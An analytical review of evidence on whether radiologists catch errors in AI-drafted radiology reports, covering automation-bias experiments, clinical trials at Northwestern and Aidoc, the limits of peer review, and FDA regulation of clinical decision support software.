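In all these experiments the AI output was a category or a mark on the image. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues came closer to the everyday task of checking a draft in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024). They had GPT-4 insert the findings from the original reports of 20 chest CTs into a standard template for a normal scan. In half the cases GPT-4 also added one to three errors, such as false or missing findings. One board-certified radiologist and two residents then corrected these drafts against the images. For comparison, the three readers wrote other reports by editing the plain template.

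The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with a draft, although one reader's average time rose. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 errors in 29, so a few errors either way would reverse the result. Only about 15 of the reports began with a draft containing planted errors. If those drafts contained 30 errors in all and the readers missed six, the observed miss rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 39%.

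The main result also doesn't show how many of the planted errors survived, because it covers all significant errors in the signed reports, including any the readers introduced. Half the drafts were essentially correct, since they contained the original radiologist's findings. These drafts may have prevented enough errors to hide any harm from the incorrect ones. Acosta and colleagues compared each kind of draft with the template and found no significant difference, but they acknowledge that the groups were too small for firm conclusions.

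One design choice probably made added findings easier to catch than omissions. The software highlighted every abnormal statement in the draft, whether or not it was correct. If GPT-4 had invented fluid around the lung, the sentence would have stood out. If it had left out real fluid, the draft would have kept the template's "No pleural effusion" in plain text. (Four of the seven researchers also work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.)

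No larger published experiment seems to have planted errors in full drafts and asked radiologists to check them against the images, but there are larger tests with text alone. In one, researchers inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports and asked radiologists to find them. According to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), senior radiologists found 89.3% and attending physicians 80.0%. These readers knew they were looking for errors, which should have made them more alert than someone signing a routine report, but they had no scan to check the text against.

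The radiologists who helped Corbière and colleagues test RadMatch had the correct report next to the altered one. They logged an average of 1.3 errors when the researchers had planted one or two, but only 4.2 when the researchers had planted five to seven. They may not have considered some of the planted changes errors, so the lower count doesn't prove that they overlooked the rest. In 32 readings of reports without planted errors, they logged only three errors.

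### Experiments in which readers resisted

In many breast screening programmes, two readers assess each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what second readers do when the first reader is an AI system. The study used mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers. Either the AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas first, and four other radiologists then confirmed, dismissed or added marks. All the marks looked alike, but in a randomly chosen half of the cases, the second reader knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI.

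Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

Before the test, the second readers received a summary of the AI's typical mistakes, which may have made them sceptical. But scepticism about AI can't have influenced the cases where they didn't know the source. The AI's false alarms may simply have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its marks on benign macrocalcifications, coarse calcium deposits that are usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

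Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, but no correct marks by human first readers. Although they caught more of the AI's errors than of the radiologists', final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

A larger trial in pathology seems even more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. The pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it in only 32 pairs, and had adopted a wrong AI diagnosis in only 12 of those.

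But the AI was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264 readings, and pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of those. In 93 of them, their final diagnosis matched the AI's error. They had made an error without AI in 81 of the 93, so the AI didn't cause those mistakes, but nor did the pathologists catch them. Subtracting the 81 from 120 leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist had been right alone. Twelve of these ended with the AI's error, or at least 31%. That is close to the 34% of correct readings that radiologists gave up for wrong advice in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues. (The pathologists' two readings were at least four weeks apart, so some changes of mind would have happened anyway.)

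The pathologists also rejected or overlooked a lot of good advice. The trial's totals imply that they were wrong in roughly 350 readings where the AI was right. The same problem appears in a randomised trial summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

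### Why the results differ so much

Part of the variation comes from what researchers count. Some report the share of wrong AI outputs that readers accept, and others the share of all readings that the AI made worse. The second figure is a product of three probabilities:

P(AI causes an error) = P(AI wrong) × P(reader right alone, given AI wrong) × P(reader adopts the error, given both)

In the pathology trial, this is 2.3% × 32.5% × 30.8%, or about 0.2%, if we take 39 as the number of readings in which the pathologist had been right without the AI. If the AI had been wrong 30% of the time, as it was for the later mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the result would have been 3%, all else being equal. How safe readers seem therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, as well as on how readily they accept its mistakes.

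How often the AI is wrong probably also changes how readers behave. Readers who keep encountering errors have reason to become suspicious, while those who use a system that is nearly always right get little practice in overruling it. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rarer in the images they see. If the same is true of AI errors, radiologists will catch a smaller share of them in practice than in experiments where a third of the outputs are wrong. In an editorial quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser says that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

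Experience protected readers in several of these studies, but more against some kinds of error than others. The neuroradiologists were not misled by false aneurysms, while mammography readers with a median of 14 years' experience missed many cancers that the software hadn't marked. Perhaps expertise mostly helps readers judge a spot that somebody has pointed out. An expert can recognise a marked vessel loop at once, but she can't apply her knowledge to an unmarked cancer until she looks at it.

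The best evidence on time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They had limited time for half the images. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

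The experts seldom had to choose between their own number and the AI's, since they could settle somewhere between the two. Researchers often measure this pull with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (AI estimate − own first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, they have moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own. Its influence was stronger under time pressure and weaker among more experienced participants. Measurements in a radiology report could shift in the same way. A radiologist who would have measured a nodule at 9 mm might sign a report that says 11 mm after seeing 13 mm in the AI's draft.

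Finally, whether radiologists notice an error depends partly on whether the AI has added a finding or missed one. In the double-reading study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%), counting human and AI first readers together. A reader checking a false mark has a particular spot to examine, but must search the whole image for a missed cancer. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* uses a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting the software when it has overlooked something.

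### From suggestions to prose

Errors are easier to accept in a draft report than in a suggested category. The mammography readers had to enter a rating for every case, even when they agreed with the suggestion. A radiologist checking a draft may have 20 sentences to review, and she accepts any that she leaves unchanged.

The result about missed cancers probably carries over best to AI-drafted reports, because a draft that omits a tumour resembles a mammogram without a prompt. The draft may be worse, since it can also state that the lungs are clear. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients, similarly reports that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

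The same review reports a more encouraging result for speech-recognition notes, where human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But people who check a transcript can often compare it with what they remember saying or hearing. A radiologist who opens an image-based draft before looking at the scan has no similar memory to compare it with.

Some errors should be easier to catch in a written draft than in a single category, because a draft may contradict itself or describe a breathing tube in a patient who plainly doesn't have one. But the experiments with written rationales showed that good prose can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

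*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* comes closer to text-based drafting. Radiologists diagnosed 500 cases alone and with support from the language model DeepSeek-R1. With that support, they changed 128 diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse, and accuracy rose from about 77% to 93%. Even so, 24 of the 34 diagnoses that were wrong at the end had been right before the radiologists used the AI. Junior radiologists changed their diagnoses more often than senior ones (30.0% of cases versus 21.2%).

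The numbers themselves don't transfer to drafts. They don't imply that inexperienced radiologists will miss 80% of errors in AI drafts, or that only 0.2% of signed reports will contain an error the AI caused. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Training may not be enough to prevent them, since the same review describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

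Acosta and colleagues call for a much larger trial that uses real AI drafts and measures each type of error separately. To reliably detect a difference such as radiologists missing 20% of omissions but 10% of added findings, the trial would need about 200 errors of each type, and more if a few difficult scans accounted for many of the errors. Their pilot had roughly 30 errors in total.

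## Are final reports better or worse when they start from an AI draft?

On average, reports that radiologists finish from AI drafts seem to be about as accurate as those they write from scratch, and perhaps more accurate. Most radiologists also finish them faster. In the studies behind these findings, the AI made its own mistakes, whereas Acosta and colleagues planted errors in the drafts for their pilot. But researchers have mostly compared average quality, which doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes ended up in signed reports.

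### X-rays at Northwestern Medicine

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, June 2025) describes what seems to have been the first test of AI drafts in live clinical practice. The test ran from November 2023 to April 2024 at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. The model, trained on about 4.2 million of the system's own X-ray studies, drafted reports for every part of the body, typically in about three seconds. Radiologists could load the draft into their dictation software, edit it and sign. They had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently, and doctors outside the trial couldn't see the draft.

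The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists had finished from the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they started using it. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who never used the model took 184 seconds per report before its introduction and 194 seconds afterwards, so a general speed-up in the department doesn't explain the decrease.

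The time saved varied widely between radiologists, however. The supplement by Huang and colleagues lists 22 radiologists, seven of whom were slower with drafts. The three busiest wrote about two thirds of the assisted reports. One of them saved 59 seconds per report, and the other two each saved less than three seconds per report. If we multiply each radiologist's saving by their number of reports, the one who saved 59 seconds accounts for nearly four fifths of the net time saved. Only one of the 22 came close to doubling their efficiency, although co-author Samir Abboud says in an article by Freeman (2025), *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*, that the model "doubled our efficiency".

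The researchers had other radiologists review 800 of the reports, half of them written with drafts. The reviewers interpreted the images themselves and then scored each report from 1 to 4, without knowing who had written it or whether the writer had used a draft. The scores for clinical accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers also counted addenda that corrected mistakes: 16 among the earlier reports and 17 among the assisted ones.

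The radiologists did more than sign the drafts. For a typical chest X-ray, their edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count, and for other X-rays to 63%. One draft described the joint spaces in a painful knee as preserved, and the radiologist changed this to mild osteoarthritis with some narrowing. In a lung transplant candidate's report, another radiologist added a new nodular opacity that the draft had left out. But many edits may have been stylistic, and a count of changed words doesn't include errors that the radiologists left uncorrected.

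The comparison also wasn't random. Radiologists chose when to load a draft, and if they did so mostly for straightforward X-rays, the assisted reports would have looked quicker and more accurate whatever the model contributed. The peer review was small, too. If 4% of ordinary reports contained a serious error and drafts raised this to 6%, a comparison of 400 reports with 400 others would miss the difference about three times out of four. (Eight of the study's 14 authors reported patents or patent applications.)

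### Faster with practice

Hong and colleagues, who also ran the large test of unedited drafts, have published two studies of how radiologists work with drafts of chest X-ray reports. In the first, five radiologists read 758 X-rays in one session without drafts and another with them. Two thoracic radiologists then graded the reports, according to MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*. With drafts, the average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, and scores for agreement and quality improved, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the radiologists also detected 90.8% of widened mediastinums (a broad shadow between the lungs that can indicate a torn aorta) with drafts, compared with 84.3% without them.

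In the second study, from September 2025, five radiologists used AI drafts throughout the trial, and their average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 seconds at the end. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) credits the drafts with this reduction of about a quarter. But because the radiologists were already using drafts at the start, the figures show that they got faster at working with drafts, not how much time a draft saves.

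Over the same period, the share of drafts that the radiologists accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Unless the later X-rays were easier or somebody improved the model, the increase must have come from a change in the radiologists. They may have learned that some of the model's odd phrases were harmless, or they may have been checking less carefully. Finding out which would require examining the additional accepted drafts for errors.

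The radiologists distinguished between easy and hard cases, accepting 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% of those for X-rays that showed disease.

### Where the saved time comes from

A radiologist who finishes sooner may have typed less, which is harmless, or looked at the scan less, which may not be. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, used an eye tracker to separate the two. (The journal *Radiology* published the study in 2026, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*.)

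Six trainee radiologists and two medical students in Aachen, Germany, reported on the same 35 intensive-care chest X-rays in three ways, first by typing free text, then by filling in a blank template, and finally by checking a template that AI had filled in. The template covered five kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The researchers compared the answers with the majority vote of six experts, using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

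| | Free text | Blank template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, four novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, four more experienced readers | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |

The template saved 51 seconds, and the AI's suggestions saved only another 12. But the suggestions did improve accuracy. Compared with the blank template, they reduced missed findings from 107 to 89 and false findings from 451 to 311.

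The more experienced readers looked at the X-ray about as long with AI as without it. The novices looked for about half as long with the AI-filled template as with the blank one, although with four people this difference was not statistically significant. They still became more accurate because the AI was very good, scoring 0.81 on its own, better than any reader in any condition. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-ray would have outscored all the readers, so a high score in a test like this can come from either careful checking or trust in the software.

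The readers lost accuracy by rejecting good suggestions. Six of the eight reported low trust in the AI, which the researchers had introduced to them as a work in progress.

The scoring also didn't cover every finding. With both templates, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the lungs and heart. The template had no entry for a pneumothorax or a broken bone, so overlooking one didn't affect the score. The study therefore shows that AI suggestions helped readers with the listed findings, but not whether readers missed more of the others.

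AI support doesn't always raise accuracy, even on average. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four commercial AI products for chest X-rays. Some radiologists saved 6 to 17 seconds per case, but diagnostic accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

### Aidoc's results from 20,000 cases

The most favourable figures come from Aidoc, the maker of First Read, which announced them on 30 November 2026. Radiologists outside the original readings graded more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER. They did not know which reports their colleagues had prepared with First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the company's results:

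| | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes this as 45% fewer important discrepancies on CT and 31% fewer on chest X-rays. In absolute terms, that is about two fewer per 100 CTs and one or two fewer per 100 X-rays. If First Read caused the improvement, that is a large benefit for a busy hospital.

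The CT results matter most because there is little other evidence. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) tested AI drafts for abdominal and pelvic CT with seven radiologists and 50 cases, and described the test as the first of its kind.

The radiologists who worked without First Read don't seem to have been unusually careless. *RADAR* (2026) puts the usual rate of discrepancies at 3–5% of routine readings, and higher in emergency departments. With so many cases, chance is also unlikely to explain the improvement, unless one of the groups was very small.

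A more important problem is that it is unclear how cases ended up in each group. The announcement calls the study preliminary, and no paper with the full methods seems to have accompanied it. The groups may have differed in difficulty. For example, say radiologists make an important mistake on 2% of simple CTs and 6% of complicated ones, with or without a draft. If 90% of the CTs read with First Read were simple, the error rate in that group would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4%. If only 40% of the CTs read without it were simple, their error rate would be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.4%. Aidoc reported these same two rates, so a different mix of cases could explain its result even if the drafts had no effect.

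There is no evidence that this happened, and the imbalance would have to be large. But a difference in who used First Read could have the same effect, for example if the radiologists most eager to use it were also the most careful. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning cases at random, or reduce it by adjusting for the radiologist and the type of case.

Aidoc also has an interest in the result. Its chief executive, Elad Walach, was fairly cautious in an August 2026 interview with MedTech Dive. He said the company still had trials to finish and that "the biggest risk is automation".

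### When a colleague's agreement stands in for the truth

Northwestern and Aidoc both judged reports by whether another radiologist agreed with them. This is practical, but a reviewer can overlook a real error or object to a correct report. Let *m* be the share of reports with a real error, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, and *f* the share of correct reports that the reviewer wrongly disputes. Then

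P(disagreement) = *m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

The table shows three imaginary hospitals where reviewers wrongly dispute 2% of correct reports.

| | Reports with a real error | Errors the reviewer notices | Disagreements recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 4% | 60% | 4.3% |
| Drafts halve the errors | 2% | 60% | 3.2% |
| Drafts only make errors harder to notice | 4% | 30% | 3.1% |

Peer review would make the last two hospitals look almost the same, even though one has halved its errors and the other has prevented none. The last case is plausible because a draft could stop radiologists from writing "left" instead of "right", which any reviewer would spot, but also make them more likely to overlook faint nodules that it omits. The reviewer may well overlook those nodules too.

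Peer review can also understate a benefit. In the second hospital, real errors fell by half but recorded disagreements fell by only about a quarter, because reviewers kept disputing correct reports. If the cases in Aidoc's two groups were similar, the true improvement could be larger than the published one.

Reviewers also disagree about which errors matter, as they did in the RadMatch tests by Corbière and colleagues. Northwestern's reviewers all gave the same accuracy score in only 61% of cases. Such random disagreement makes a real effect harder to detect.

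Hiding a report's source from the reviewers helps only if they can't guess it. Northwestern's software kept the format uniform by giving the model the same radiologist's name for all chest X-rays and another's for the rest, so a reviewer from the same hospitals might have recognised the style. The reviewers rated the wording of chest reports higher when the radiologist had used a draft, and their preference for the wording may have influenced their accuracy scores.

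A stronger test uses evidence that neither reader had. The Seoul study of unedited drafts used CTs taken on the same day as the X-rays, but a biopsy or the patient's later course can also work. These tests cost more, and not every patient has a second scan or a biopsy.

### Why addenda reveal so little

Radiologists write an addendum only when somebody notices a mistake after the report is signed, perhaps because the patient gets worse or returns for another scan, so most mistakes probably never get one. If 3–5% of routine readings contain a discrepancy, a set of 11,980 reports should have about 360 to 600. Northwestern counted 16 addenda in one set of that size and 17 in the other, which is a very small fraction even though many discrepancies are too minor to need a correction.

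Suppose 4% of the earlier reports, or about 480, contained an error, and one error in 30 led to an addendum, for a total of 16 addenda. If drafts had increased the errors by a quarter, there would have been 120 more wrong reports but only four more addenda. Counts this small vary by more than four by chance. The observed figures are compatible with anything from roughly half to twice as many addenda with drafts.

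A hospital that checks finished reports against AI results can find mistakes that nothing in the reports would have revealed. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) used software to compare radiologists' reports on more than 111,000 CT scans with AI results that nobody had opened. In 46 cases the AI had reported a finding that the radiologist had not, and a second look at the images confirmed the finding in 26 of them.

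### Findings too rare to measure

Northwestern's figures for pneumothorax are based on alerts from unedited drafts, though they are often quoted with the results for final reports. For about 11 weeks, software searched the drafts of 97,651 X-ray studies for an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. It recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone, so the alerts could not have improved any report.

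The radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the software flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 85%. In eight of the nine missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain. Specificity was 99.9%, but that is easy to achieve for a condition this rare, since even software that never raised an alert would score 100%.

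The final reports also served as the reference standard here, so a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed did not count as an error. When a radiologist had started from the model's draft, the reference standard itself came partly from the model.

The alerts could still be valuable. They were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. An alert might have kept one patient from going home from the emergency department with a large pneumothorax that the preliminary reading had missed. The hospital called the patient back six hours later.

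The study was far too small to show whether drafts make radiologists more or less likely to miss a pneumothorax. At the rate of 33 cases in 97,651 X-ray studies, the 11,980 assisted reports would include about four cases, and the 400 that went to peer review would probably include none. To reliably detect a rise in missed cases from 10% to 20%, researchers would again need about 200 cases in each group, or about 590,000 X-rays per group at this rate. A study that deliberately collected X-rays with a pneumothorax would need far fewer, but the radiologists might be more alert than in daily work.

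### How AI errors can survive a better average

A draft can improve reports on average and still cause mistakes, because the AI and the radiologist often make errors on different patients. The Mayo study showed that radiologists leave things out too, so even an imperfect draft can help.

Suppose a radiologist working alone would make an important error in 40 of 1,000 reports. AI drafts help her avoid 20 of these errors, but in another 50 cases the draft is wrong where she would have been right alone. She corrects 42 of those drafts and accepts the other eight. Her total falls to 40 − 20 + 8 = 28 errors, a 30% reduction. Peer review would probably show this improvement, even though eight patients have a wrong report because of the AI.

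The average also weights every error in a category equally. If the 20 errors she avoided mostly involved small patches of collapsed lung and the eight new ones were missed tumours, her patients might be worse off even though her error rate has fallen.

This is why the good results in live practice don't contradict the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice. A radiologist could accept a third of the AI's errors and still do better with it than without it, if the AI rarely made errors and often caught hers.

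To find out how many draft errors remain in final reports, researchers would have to identify drafts with errors and compare them with the signed versions. Northwestern may already have the data, since its database stores both. Independent radiologists could check a sample of drafts against the images, then see which errors the signing radiologist had corrected. If 12.7% of the drafts had an omission, as reviewers found for MAIRA-X in the study by Sharma and colleagues, a sample of about 1,600 would include about 200 drafts with omissions.

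## What do regulators, laws and professional bodies require?

Most of the rules that apply to AI-drafted reports call for a human who can check the software's output, and a few require a clinician to check it. None of the main ones requires proof that the checking catches errors. In the United States, software that drafts from the scan is subject to medical device regulation, which software that drafts from a radiologist's findings can mostly avoid.

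### Which drafting software the FDA regulates

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress took some software that helps clinicians make decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. The agency explains how it interprets this exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued a new version of this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the text that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

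1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
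4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she makes a decision about a patient.

An image-based draft fails the first criterion because the software analyses a medical image. The FDA's examples of such analysis include making measurements and working out the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. Software that generated the sentence "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" from a CT would be both measuring and locating a nodule.

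A text-based draft meets the first two criteria because the FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information. The impression is more difficult because it often gives one specific diagnosis. The FDA considers software to support a professional's judgement when it offers a list of options, even a ranked one, but not when it produces a single diagnosis or directive. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told AuntMinnie that under the previous guidance, from 2022, the agency would have regulated software that drafted an impression with a single diagnosis.

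Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA exercises *enforcement discretion* when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. One of the agency's examples is software that analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should then review, revise and finalise the text.

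The FDA says the same software would come back under regulation if it analysed the image to generate the findings or make measurements, or if it based the diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. It is unclear how the agency would apply the second condition to a language model that answers from its training and then attaches a suitable guideline, as models often do.

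The table applies the FDA's examples to radiology.

| What the software does | Status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Reads a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures, and lists follow-up options | Not a device, if it also meets the fourth criterion |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends one diagnosis, where only one is appropriate | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
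| Finds or measures a nodule on the scan and writes the finding | A regulated device |
| Uses a radiologist's findings in a suspected stroke to indicate whether to transfer the patient | A regulated device, because the decision is urgent |

The legal preference for lists over single answers doesn't match the evidence on safety very well. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses misled radiologists more than a single diagnosis did, although that result is based on very few cases in which the AI was wrong.

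Products that combine several functions are harder to classify. The FDA accepts results from authorised devices as medical information if the software uses them in line with the device's labelling. Its example is a statement that a detection program has made twelve annotations. A text-based tool could therefore probably include the output of an authorised nodule detector without itself counting as image analysis, although the detector would still be a regulated device.

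The exemption is law, but the guidance is not binding. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means it recommends something without requiring it, and it uses "should" for reviewing, revising and finalising the radiology summary. Developers may also meet the fourth criterion in other ways. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but lawyers saw less change. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

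### Review, automation bias and time

The fourth criterion matters most for validation. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results. The output should include relevant details about the individual patient and identify any missing or corrupted information, such as an earlier report that failed to load.

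These recommendations cover more than traceability, because knowing how the software performed in clinical studies gives a radiologist some idea of how far to trust it. But the FDA does not set a minimum accuracy for exempt software. If a developer honestly reported mediocre results, the radiologist would know to be careful, and the software could still be exempt.

The FDA connects the criterion to automation bias, which it says can lead users to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It calls the second an error of omission, meaning a mistake by the user rather than a finding missing from a draft. The agency argues that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user does not have enough time to consider other information. It therefore does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion.

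This rule applies even if the software doesn't process images. In one example, software uses a radiologist's score of a head CT to identify whether a patient with a suspected stroke should start a particular drug. In another, it uses the radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether the patient should go to a major stroke centre. The FDA regulates both as devices. It might do the same for a text-based impression that recommended urgent treatment, although the guidance's example of a radiology summary includes nothing about urgency.

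Experimental evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a time limit made the errors that followed wrong AI advice larger but not more frequent.

The FDA's test of urgency concerns the patient, not the radiologist's workload. A follow-up CT of a lung nodule is not urgent, so software that summarises the findings can qualify for the exemption, even though the radiologist may have 80 other scans to report that day. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA expects the professional to have enough time to understand the basis of a recommendation, but the exemption doesn't require anyone to measure whether she does.

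A developer meets the criterion by making independent review possible, whether or not the radiologist then carries one out. The guidance sets no firm test for this, though it says developers may in some cases need usability testing to see whether their design meets the criterion.

The exemption is easier to defend than it might seem, because a radiologist can quickly check a text-based draft against the findings she has just stated.

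### The petition for a lighter pathway

Companies that want to sell regulated radiology software in the United States usually apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the software is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Harrison.ai, whose drafting software later received a breakthrough designation, wanted to make this process easier. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the request that the consultancy Rubrum Advising submitted for the company on 21 October 2025.

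The petition covered four types of software: programs that detect suspicious areas, programs that assess them, programs that do both, and triage programs that alert staff to urgent scans. A manufacturer with one earlier clearance could have released further products of the same general type without a new 510(k), though clearance for a triage program would have counted only towards other triage programs. In exchange, the manufacturer would have had to monitor the product after release, publish certain information and make sure users were trained. None of the four types drafts reports, but the main question in the dispute was whether radiologists notice when software is wrong, which also matters for AI-drafted reports.

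Harrison.ai argued that patients were losing out. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that radiologists in Sydney or London can use tools that detect hundreds of findings while those in Chicago cannot.

Most of the public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America warned that radiology AI may fail silently, with missed findings or delayed diagnoses while the device appears to be working normally. The society argued that without an assessment before sale, such failures could go unrecognised while affecting patients.

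In its comment of 24 February, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) listed conditions the FDA should impose if it granted the petition, rather than simply supporting or opposing it. These included a public summary of each product and mandatory participation in an independent national registry. The ACR also reported its members' concern that an exemption would shift the job of assuring safety from manufacturers and the regulator to hospitals and radiologists. US practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions might cover the cost themselves, but many smaller practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

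The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency did not accept one clearance as proof that a manufacturer can develop the next product properly. The FDA had reviewed every application for one type of detection or diagnosis software over several years and found that it had put them all on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. Many of these applications came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. Harrison.ai interprets the same figure as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its evidence requirements.

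The petition also stated that radiologists readily detect changes in a device's safety and effectiveness by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this, saying that for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the reader's and the software's findings match the actual disease until the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

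The agency's reasoning fits the study by Taib and colleagues, in which experienced screening readers had the images but still missed many of the cancers the software had not marked.

Some proposals for reform assume that qualified users will catch errors. Harrison.ai supports replacing studies of radiologists using the software with tests of the software alone, arguing that clinicians routinely verify its recommendations. The ACR similarly wrote that studies showing improved reader performance might become less relevant if the FDA required users to be able to interpret the images without the device.

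Radiologists who can interpret an image independently may not do so when they review an AI draft. Testing the software alone measures its error rate, but only a study with radiologists can show how many of those errors they leave in the report. Such studies are slow and expensive, and they could be smaller or better designed. But if regulators dropped them for drafting software, they would lose their main pre-sale evidence of whether review works.

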